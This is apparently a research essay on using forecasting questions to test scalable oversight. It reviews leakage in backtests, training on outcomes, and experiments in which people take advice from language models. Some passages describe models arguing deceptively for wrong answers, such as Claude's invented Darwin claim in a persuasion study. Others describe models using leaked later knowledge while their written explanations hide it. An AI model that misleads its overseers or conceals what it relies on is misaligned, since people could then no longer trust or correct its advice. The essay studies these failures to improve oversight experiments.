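Questions written after the event can also reveal their own answers. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that an AI had written from news reports, and gave it no other information. On new four-choice questions from the same source, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions that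 people had written in advance for the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

### Search results that leak later facts

AI forecasters usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages from after the chosen date. Search engines' date filters are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a page may really be old, but a present-day program ranked it highly, and that ranking can hint at what happened later. Deleting every page that mentions later events would not remove this clue.

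El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often the filters fail. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded the pages for leakage.

| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
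|---|---|---|
| Strong later evidence about the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

The leaks took several forms. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a list of launches that dated from 2017 but included entries up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that appeared beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer through what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

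El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong evidence or the answer, its score improved to 0.108. That difference is more than six times the 0.02 gap between superforecasters and the best AI models on ForecastBench in October 2025. Leaks would distort an ordinary backtest less, because the researchers selected questions with at least one page that gave the answer and, in the second condition, showed the model only leaky pages.

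A second filter that reads the pages helps but misses some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that of 10,000 search results checked after passing such a filter, 137 (1.37%) still stated facts from after the chosen date. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results for a question would meet at least one about half the time, although many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question. It is safer to let the forecaster search only an archive saved before the events took place.

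### Training data that run past the cut-off

A model without web access may still have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for a model's knowledge as a guide for users, but the model may know about later events. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They concede that the model may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Asking only about events after the model's release is safer, but it leaves fewer past events to ask about, and mostly ones with short horizons.

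Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not work well either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only information from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and others resolved after every model's training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. About 98% of the models' written explanations did not mention later facts, so a person reading them would have found almost no sign that the models were using later knowledge.

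Part of that gap may be legitimate, because models know more about the months just before their cut-off, which helps them predict events soon afterwards. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern researchers usually take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't distinguish leakage from this legitimate advantage from scores alone. Researchers also need outside information, such as a second model with similar knowledge that cannot have seen the outcomes, or an exact cut-off date at which to look for a sudden jump in accuracy.

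They also show why slight leakage matters. Suppose a model would honestly forecast $h$, and a faint memory of the outcome $o$ moves its forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the truth. Its Brier score becomes

$$\big((1-w)h+wo-o\big)^2=(1-w)^2(h-o)^2$$

With $w=0.5$, the score falls to a quarter of its honest value, so putting half the weight on the leaked answer produces three-quarters of the possible gain. For example, a model that would have given 40% to an event that happened now gives it 70%, and its score improves from 0.36 to 0.09.

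Zhang and Stadie found one suspicious jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cut-off in December 2025. They found no significant leakage in the other models, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11. Smaller leakage could still exceed the capability gap that an oversight experiment is meant to measure.

Human overseers in a backtest may also remember how the events turned out, because they lived through them. Backtests of oversight therefore work best with obscure questions, or with an older and weaker model as the overseer.

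### Betting on one outcome

The forecaster in Paleka and colleagues' example who treats one side's election victory as certain can exploit a backtest as easily as a contest, because all the questions come from the same period. They also give a simpler example. A hidden coin toss decides whether all the events in a set have a two-thirds chance of happening or all have a one-third chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says 67% can expect 0.222 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.333 if it is one-third, which averages 0.278. A second gambler always says 33% and does well when the first does badly. On a long enough list of questions, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, although both are worse on average.

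A researcher who backtests many possible advisers on one period and keeps the best may choose one that took big risks and got lucky. Testing on several periods with different starting dates, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, makes this less likely because no single event, such as an election, then affects every score.

### Learning from the next day's events

Next-day questions remove most of these problems because their outcomes don't exist yet and so can't leak. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains AI agents on such questions in a daily cycle.

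1. Programs gather upcoming events from 72 websites and turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model removes unsuitable ones, which leaves about 2,000 a day, and the system picks 500 that cover a range of subjects.
2. At 20:00 the agent searches the web, reasons about each question and gives a probability. It makes four separate attempts at every question, and the system stores each one in full, including the searches and reasoning.
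3. At 20:30 the next day, other programs look up the outcomes on the original websites.
4. The system gives each stored attempt a reward equal to minus its Brier score, so the best possible reward is 0 and the worst is −1.
5. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that searches and reasoning like those in the better attempts become more likely.

In the last step, the system compares the four attempts. Suppose they gave an event 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happened. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30, so training favours whatever led to the two higher forecasts. If the event was unlikely and happened by luck, training has favoured the worse forecasts, and the model needs many other questions to correct this.

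Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models in this way for eight days. They saved a copy of each model after every day and later tested the originals and all the copies on the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. Because every copy answered the same questions, easier questions can't explain the improvement.

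Over five days, an average of 35.65% of outcomes were still missing when the system looked for them. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions, so only about 320 of each day's 500 contribute to training. Discarding them could also bias the training if one answer goes missing more often than the other. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and websites promptly report the outcomes of all 30 but of only half the other 70. The model would then train on 30 "yes" and 35 "no" answers and learn that such events happen 46% of the time instead of 30%. Waiting another day would recover some of the missing answers, as Han and colleagues do in a separate daily benchmark.

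An oversight experiment could follow the same cycle, with overseers who forecast before and after hearing from an adviser, but it would probably allow fewer than 365 useful revisions a year. Under the assumptions used earlier for comparing two forecasters, detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score takes about 520 independent questions, which is more than FutureWorld scores in a day and a half. Overseers' time is also a limit, since answering 500 questions a day at five minutes each would take about 42 hours of work daily.

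### Training on past news

Two other groups train on events that have already happened, which removes the wait but brings back the risk of leakage.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model news articles from before a chosen date and asked it about events in the following days or weeks. After a separate AI model looked up the outcome, they rewarded the forecasting model with a logarithmic score. Training improved its Brier score by 27% on 293 Metaculus questions, from 0.247 to 0.179, and by 19% on 500 questions that an AI had written from news, from 0.243 to 0.198.

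Before training, the model was hardly better than someone who always says 50%, and much of its problem was poor calibration. On the Metaculus questions, its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 22 percentage points before training and 10 afterwards. If the error was about the same size at every probability, better calibration accounts for 0.22² − 0.10², or nearly 0.04, of the 0.068 improvement. The rest would come from better discrimination.

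In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made training questions from past news because they considered waiting for new events too slow. AI models produced some 52,000 questions with short written answers from about 248,000 articles. One question asked who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answer, even though the models had been told to avoid this. Training a model on unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for such hints. Training improved the forecasts once Chandak and colleagues had removed the hints.

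| | FutureWorld | Future-as-Label | Chandak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Arrive the next day | Already known | Already known |
| Questions for training | 500 a day for 8 days, before discards | 5,120 | About 52,000, plus 2,000 from Metaculus |
| Size of model (parameters) | 3 to 8 billion | 32 billion | 8 billion |
| Main protection against leakage | The event has not happened | Publication dates of articles | Saved news archive, with no articles from the last month before resolution |

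The last row matters because both studies of past news trained Qwen3 models, and Chandak and colleagues note that the developer has not published a cut-off date for them. The developer released the models in April 2025, so Chandak and colleagues tested theirs only on events from May to August. Turtel and colleagues state that their training events came after the model's cut-off, but their test questions begin in February 2025, before the release, so some outcomes could have been in the model's original training data. This probably doesn't explain much of the 27%, because the model before this training would have had the same information and still scored 0.247.

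In these systems, no person rates the forecasts, so the reward doesn't depend on whether raters can recognise a good answer. Outcomes can therefore replace the human grader when they come quickly. This also affects how much we can learn from such questions about supervising work that has no quick outcome.

In Future-as-Label, an AI model decides what happened, and it can be wrong, as the AI agents in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* sometimes were. The reward also depends only on the final probability, so a forecast with a misleading explanation gets the same reward as one with an honest explanation and the same probability.

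### Scoring only the questions that have resolved

Researchers can also save time by asking about the whole year and scoring whatever has resolved so far, but this skews the resolved questions toward "yes". Suppose they ask in January about 100 events, each with a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, spread evenly over the months. By the end of January, two or three will have happened. The researchers can't mark the other questions "no" yet, because those events could still happen, so every resolved question has the answer "yes".

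| Forecast for every event | Brier score on questions resolved by end of January | Expected Brier score at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

Researchers who chose their adviser in February would pick the wrong one, because the forecaster who exaggerates wildly looks nearly perfect and the one who is exactly right looks very poor.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in real data. Of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 had a scheduled end date that was still in the future when he collected them. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026; they did so in 2021. These 35 questions were only 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" answers relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

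The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not arrived, even if the answer is already known, but this brings back the wait. Lehmann prefers to ask for a separate probability for each period. In the example, a good forecaster would give each event a 2.5% chance of happening in January. At the end of the month, researchers could score that forecast on all 100 questions, including the 97 or 98 events that had not happened.

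Early scoring can also change the forecasts themselves. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe platforms that weight a forecaster's score by the share of a question's life in which they took part. Imagine a question that is due to run for 100 days, and a forecaster who takes part only in the first ten. If the event happens on day ten, the question closes and the score counts in full. If the question runs to the end, the score counts for a tenth. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that the event happens on day ten, and otherwise it won't happen at all. The weighted Brier score they should expect from reporting $f$ is

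$$0.1\,(1-f)^2+0.9\times0.1\,f^2$$

This is lowest at $f=0.1/0.19$, or about 53%, so the platform rewards them for reporting more than five times their true belief.

Impatience alone can have a similar effect. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasters who value early rewards more than late ones gain by exaggerating the chance that an event happens soon, and they find strong evidence of this in a Metaculus tournament. The distortion can be small. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening this year, split evenly between the two halves of the year, and a forecaster values rewards from the first half 20% more. The forecaster then does best by reporting about 32%.

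Training an AI on answers as they arrive could be much worse. For most of the year, only questions answered "yes" would have outcomes, so the model would learn to give every event a high probability. FutureWorld largely avoids this because all its questions are due on the same schedule.

### From short horizons to long ones

Questions that resolve quickly are useful for developing oversight methods only if the methods that work on them also work on slower questions. There is little evidence on whether they do. Han and colleagues trained and tested on next-day questions, and Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons of days and weeks, so neither result shows whether skill learned on short horizons transfers to longer ones.

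Chandak and colleagues looked at forecasts for events up to 2028, but they could check only whether related forecasts were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Even perfectly consistent forecasts can be wrong, though, and it will be years before anyone can score many of these.

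However, a capability gap measured on next-day questions may be larger or smaller than the gap at three months. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a specially trained model scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, where higher is better. GLM-5.3, without that training, scored 48.9 and 57.4. Someone who compared the two only on short horizons would have picked the worse adviser for long ones. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that some language models had better Brier scores than market prices well before an event, but that prices were more accurate in the last hours, when traders reacted faster to news.

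For some kinds of data, models that make better short-range forecasts tend to make worse long-range ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models for a range of possible values instead of a single probability. In one test, 28 models forecast quantities such as the size of a treasury in a simulated strategy game. The rank correlation between a model's capability and the quality of its forecasts was 0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. Historical measles data from American states showed the same reversal, from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. The more capable models had detected rapid growth and projected that it would continue, so their highest estimates were far too high when it stopped.

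This reversal may be limited to series that grow ever faster and then break. It did not appear for influenza, and it weakened when the models were told that the measles figures described a communicable disease. It also did not appear in Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the simulated game. More capable models did better on those questions even at the longest horizon, so an oversight test that used only such questions would miss the reversal.

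*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theoretical explanation, though for models that predict physical and similar systems one step at a time. It proves that training on long horizons also produces good short-term forecasts, while training on short horizons gives worse long-term ones. But long horizons are harder to train on, so the best choice is a compromise. It is unknown whether language models that forecast news behave the same way.

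A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train a model on next-day questions for a few weeks, then give the trained and untrained versions the same new questions with horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days. They could test an oversight method tuned on next-day questions in the same way, by comparing overseers who use it with overseers who use the original version. The final comparison would take 90 days, but they would wait that long only once, instead of after every revision.

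## Human forecasters advised by language models

In ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, people and AI systems forecast separately. If the people can consult an AI before forecasting, a forecasting contest becomes a sandwiching experiment in which answers are graded against outcomes instead of by experts.

### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment of this kind in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, using a model that is now three years old. On 21 November 2023, they asked 991 people from the recruitment site Prolific to forecast six numbers that nobody could know until the end of December. One was Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of its network's computing power.

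Each participant could chat with one of three assistants while answering. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, without web access. The good assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, for instance by starting from base rates (how often similar things had happened). The bad assistant had instructions to ignore base rates, take extreme positions, admit no uncertainty and pass itself off as a superforecaster with an excellent record. The control group's assistant ran on an older, weaker model and had instructions not to give forecasts.

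The table shows each group's average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors on the same question. The last two columns show how far off the assistants were when the researchers asked them directly.

| Question | Control | With good assistant | With bad assistant | Good assistant's own answer | Bad assistant's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of US transport shares | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% low | 13% high |
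| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% high | 471% high |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% low | 57% high |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% low | 46% high |
| New AI papers in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% low | 322% high |
| Price of a dollar in roubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% low | 70% high |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
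| Average without hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. Without the hash-rate question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the good assistant was significantly better. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude that question after seeing the data.

Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is a far smaller number. The bad assistant exaggerated everything, and the median forecast in its group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups. On this question, its exaggeration happened to offset the participants' mistake.

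But the bad assistant also reduced the average error on four of the other five questions, probably because participants could enter any number and many had no idea how large the right one was. An assistant that overestimates the world's flights by 46% still steers people away from answers that are a hundred times too high. The medians, which a few wild guesses barely affect, support this explanation. Excluding the hash rate question, they averaged 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. So the bad assistant seems to have made the typical participant less accurate while preventing enough wild guesses to improve the average. It would probably do more harm on yes-or-no questions, because a probability can't be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

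Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another cause, that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether either assistant was better than none, because the control group had a chatbot too.

With 991 participants, the experiment measured precisely how people did on these six questions, but it provides much less information about other questions. The good assistant's advantage over the control was 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.28 that accounts for chance differences in who took part. If we also treat the six questions as a sample, using the averages in the table, the interval widens to roughly 0.02 to 0.40. The difference between the good and bad assistants was 0.04, and its interval, calculated the same way, runs from about −0.34 to 0.43. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence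 that a capable assistant helps more than a weak one that gives no forecasts, but almost no evidence about whether honest advice is better than dishonest advice.

### Adopting, checking or reworking the model's answer

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study with newer models and yes-or-no questions. The questions were 30 live contracts on the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The 78 participants worked in 26 teams of three. Fourteen teams could use one of four language models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, and 12 teams had no model. Each team discussed ten of the questions, and each member then gave their own probability. Afterwards, Ming sorted the participants who had a model by how they had used it.

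| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reworked the answer in a long exchange with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reworked the answer did better than any of the models alone. But they may have been better forecasters to begin with, and questionnaires showed them to be more curious and intellectually humble than the other model users. Their results may also be weaker evidence than those of nine independent people, since teammates discussed the questions together. All 42 people with a model, taken together rather than sorted afterwards, averaged about 0.136, which was hardly better than the people without one and far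 worse than the models alone.

People who used the model to check their own guess did worse than someone who always says 50%. Ming attributes this to their using the model to reinforce what they already believed. People who adopted the model's answer scored worse than the roughly 0.055 they should have got by copying it exactly, so they must have received worse answers than Ming did or changed them for the worse.

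Some of the data look odd. Ming excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares. The confidence interval for people without a model also implies that their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Luck on ten yes-or-no questions would normally produce several times as much variation. Ming presents the study as preparation for a larger replication, which is needed to check its figures.

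### Combining forecasts by rule

If people with a model do worse than the model, it is worth asking what a fixed rule would achieve with the same two forecasts. Suppose the overseer's forecast is $g$ and the adviser's is $f$. A rule can move the overseer a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the adviser, to $g+\lambda(f-g)$. With $\lambda=0$ the overseer ignores the advice, and with $\lambda=1$ they copy it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best fraction, which can be written as

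$$\lambda^*=\frac12+\frac{B_g-B_f}{2D}$$

$B_g$ and $B_f$ are the two Brier scores, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the forecasts. The overseer should give some weight even to a less accurate adviser, as long as the adviser's Brier score is worse by less than $D$. For example, if the two forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, $D$ is 0.04. An adviser whose score is 0.02 worse should then get a weight of a quarter, and following the rule improves the overseer's score by $\lambda^{*2}D$, or 0.0025.

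Tiwari and colleagues took 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and added forecasts from four open-weight language models. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts (0.095 against 0.076). But a weighted combination of the existing and model forecasts, with weights learned from earlier outcomes, was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone.

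The models helped least on questions where many people had already contributed. Their combined weight was about 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. The gain from combining forecasts also fell by half when the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. An oversight experiment should therefore record the adviser's probability before the adviser sees the overseer's. These results come from a backtest, though, and the gain was no longer statistically significant on a separate set of 1,173 later questions.

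Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a rule for yes-or-no decisions that calls in a second person. One person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the second person decides. Suppose each person is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

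$$h^2+2h(1-h)m$$

If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the rule is right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority vote of three people. Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets, two of them on forecasting, in which people and machines had already made separate decisions. In all six, it was more accurate than a three-person majority and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, so its users give up some accuracy to keep a person's approval on every decision.

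If the AI is always wrong, the formula gives $h^2$, or 36%, because both people then have to be right. That is worse than asking one person, but copying the AI would give 0%. The rule beats a single person only if the AI is right more than half the time. The rule also requires the first person to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who has deferred to the AI will agree with it, and then nobody calls the second person.

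### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An overseer can gain from advice without evaluating it. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chat assistant were more accurate than people alone or the assistant alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests that this was partly because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

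On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the strategy but doesn't prove they used it, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and mistakes. On the QuALITY reading test, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern. Participants could hardly know those answers in advance, so something else must explain the improvement there.

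Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions. Alone, they guess the other 60 and get 70 right on average. With an adviser, the strategy is to keep their 40 answers and copy the adviser's answers to the other 60.

| Adviser | Adviser alone | Overseer with adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right on 75% of both known and unknown questions | 75 | 85 |
| Honest, right on 90 questions, including all 40 the overseer knows | 90 | 90 |
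| Defends a side chosen by coin toss | 50 | 70 |
| Right on the 40 the overseer knows, wrong on the other 60 | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, the pair does better than either member alone, even though the overseer examines no arguments. The advantage disappears in the second row because the overseer no longer knows anything the adviser doesn't. In the last row, the adviser's answers are perfect wherever the overseer can check them, and the overseer loses 30 points by trusting the rest.

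Forecasters rarely know the answer, but they can defer in the same way. Suppose each event has either an 80% or a 20% chance of happening, and the overseer can't tell which, so they say 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25. Copying an adviser that reports the true chance improves the expected score to 0.16. Copying one that reports 20% for the likely events and 80% for the unlikely ones worsens it to 0.52. The loss from a reversed forecast is three times the gain from an honest one, so deferring improves the expected score only if the adviser reverses fewer than a quarter of its forecasts.

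Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, reported in full in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of their paper, 192 people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, which did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

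In the second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants ended up right on 73% to 74%. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and took this as support for it.

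### The comparisons an oversight test needs

These results suggest four comparisons for a forecasting study that wants to tell judgment from deference.

The first comparison is with overseers who work alone, with the same time and tools as those who get advice. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the 48 questions without any AI, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Comparing only the first guesses and final answers of the people who saw GPT-4's answers would not have shown this. They roughly tripled the odds they gave to the right answer, but most of that improvement may have come from the research.

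Researchers also need to score the adviser alone, on the same questions and the same scale. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, advice raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but they would have done better by copying the model every time, so the gain does not show that oversight succeeded.

The overseer and adviser together should then do better than several rules that require no judgment. Two such rules are copying the adviser and averaging the two forecasts. A third imitates an overseer who defers when ignorant. It keeps the overseer's first forecast if that forecast is below 40% or above 60%, and otherwise uses the adviser's. Researchers can calculate all three scores from forecasts they have already collected. If the overseers' final forecasts are no better than the third rule's, there is no evidence from the study that they evaluated the advice.

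Finally, the adviser has to be wrong some of the time, and the researchers have to know when. They can't judge from a single outcome whether a forecast of 80% was wrong, but they can reverse a random tenth of the adviser's forecasts, so that 80% becomes 20%, and have the adviser argue for the altered figure. They should keep bad advice rare, because overseers have little reason to trust an adviser that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers can't use such an adviser to study what happens when people trust an AI because it is usually right.

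None of the forecasting studies made all four comparisons. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a deliberately bad adviser but had no unaided group. Ming tested people alone, models alone and both together, but did not tamper with any advice. Tiwari and colleagues, like Berger and colleagues, combined the forecasts using formulas or fixed rules, so nobody had to decide whether to believe an adviser.

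The reversed forecasts should be scored separately. In the earlier example, an overseer who copied every forecast on 400 questions, 40 of them reversed, would expect an average score of 0.196, clearly better than the 0.25 they would get alone. The overall score would therefore make blind trust look like good judgment. On the 40 reversed questions, they would expect 0.52, which is 0.27 worse than answering 50%. That difference is about seven times the standard error, so even 40 questions would be enough to detect complete deference.

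## Persuasion and debate over questions with no known answer

Copying an adviser works well until the adviser argues for a wrong answer. Few of the assistants in the forecasting studies had instructions to mislead anyone, so those studies provide little evidence on how people cope when one does. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, let chance decide which answer each adviser had to defend. About a third of their questions were forecasts that nobody could answer at the time. (Philipp Schoenegger also led the earlier experiment with a good and a bad assistant.)

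### A quiz with honest and dishonest advisers

On 10 February 2025, 1,242 Americans took part in an online quiz, some as quiz takers and others as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and rated their confidence. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. Of the rest, half discussed every question in a chat with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading language model at the time. Those with a partner knew it might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned £10 bonuses.

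The questions came from three sets of 18. Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Illusion questions paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether South America's longest river is the Amazon or the "Oiticica". Forecasting questions were about events two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher or whether it would rain in Phoenix.

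Claude was told that the task was a role-play and that it should always pretend to be steering its partner towards the right answer. When it had to persuade someone that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, it said that his ship was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had belonged to Captain Cook.

| Share of correct answers | Adviser defended the right answer | Adviser defended the wrong answer | Average of the two |
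|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 70.2% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

These quiz takers lost at least as much to deceptive advisers as they gained from truthful ones, whereas an overseer who could tell good arguments from bad ones would gain more than they lost. The quiz takers' average confidence still rose, from 66.5% alone to 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude.

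The people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while the others had to spend at least two minutes on each question, so some of the difference may come from having more time to think. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. They may have learned to distrust Claude's style, since 91% of them recognised that they were talking to an AI.

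In a follow-up with 559 people, Schoenegger and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Deceptive advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, and truthful advice raised it by 8.3. Newer systems are probably more persuasive than the models used in either study. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI persuaded people more reliably than human experts, even when the experts had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

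### What counted as the right forecast

Nobody knew the outcomes on 10 February, so persuaders told to defend the "right" forecast needed another definition of "right". Every persuader learned how the quantity in question had changed since 27 January, for example that New York had become warmer. Claude was also told to treat the outcome it considered most likely as the right answer.

The researchers scored the forecasts in two ways. To measure persuasion, they assumed that the two-week trend pointed to the right side, and counted how often quiz takers chose the side their persuader was supposed to defend. To measure accuracy, they waited until 24 February and used the actual outcomes. Fourteen of the 18 outcomes matched the trend. On the other four questions, a persuader who sincerely argued that the trend would continue turned out to be defending the wrong answer.

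The paper shows accuracy on the forecasts only in a chart without numbers. But it gives most results both with and without the forecasts, so readers can estimate the figures for forecasts alone.

| | Trivia and illusion questions | Forecasts (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | about 80% | about 50% |
| Change in accuracy with truthful Claude | +14 points | +9 points |
| Change in accuracy with deceptive Claude | −19 points | −7 points |
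| Chose Claude's side when it was truthful | 94% | 78% |
| Chose Claude's side when it was deceptive | 40% | 57% |

Claude seems to have been just as persuasive on forecasts as on facts. On the forecasting questions, 78% of answers agreed with the trend when Claude was supposed to defend it and 43% when it was supposed to oppose it, a difference of 35 points. On the factual questions, 94% of answers were right when Claude was truthful and 60% when it was deceptive, a difference of 34 points.

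The gap in accuracy between truthful and deceptive advice was 16 points on forecasts, about half the 33 points on facts. Most of this reduction comes from how the researchers defined the right side. Pushing people towards the trend made them more accurate on 14 questions and less accurate on four. If Claude had moved people equally on all 18, the gap in accuracy would have been (14 − 4)/18, or 56%, of the 35 points, which is 19 points.

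Eighteen questions are too few to say much about forecasts in general, especially since all resolved at the same time. A bad day on the stock market could have reversed the answers about both the S&P 500 and Tesla shares. Some of the other questions were hardly uncertain, such as whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House two weeks later. The experiment did have an unaided group and advisers who defended a randomly chosen side, on questions that were still open. The quiz takers did not state a probability before hearing the advice, and the researchers did not score Claude's own forecasts.

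### Debate and consultancy

The quiz was a form of consultancy, with the quiz taker as the judge, this literature's word for the overseer. In random consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the adviser must defend, while in open consultancy the adviser chooses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in consultancies between people, many of the judge's mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

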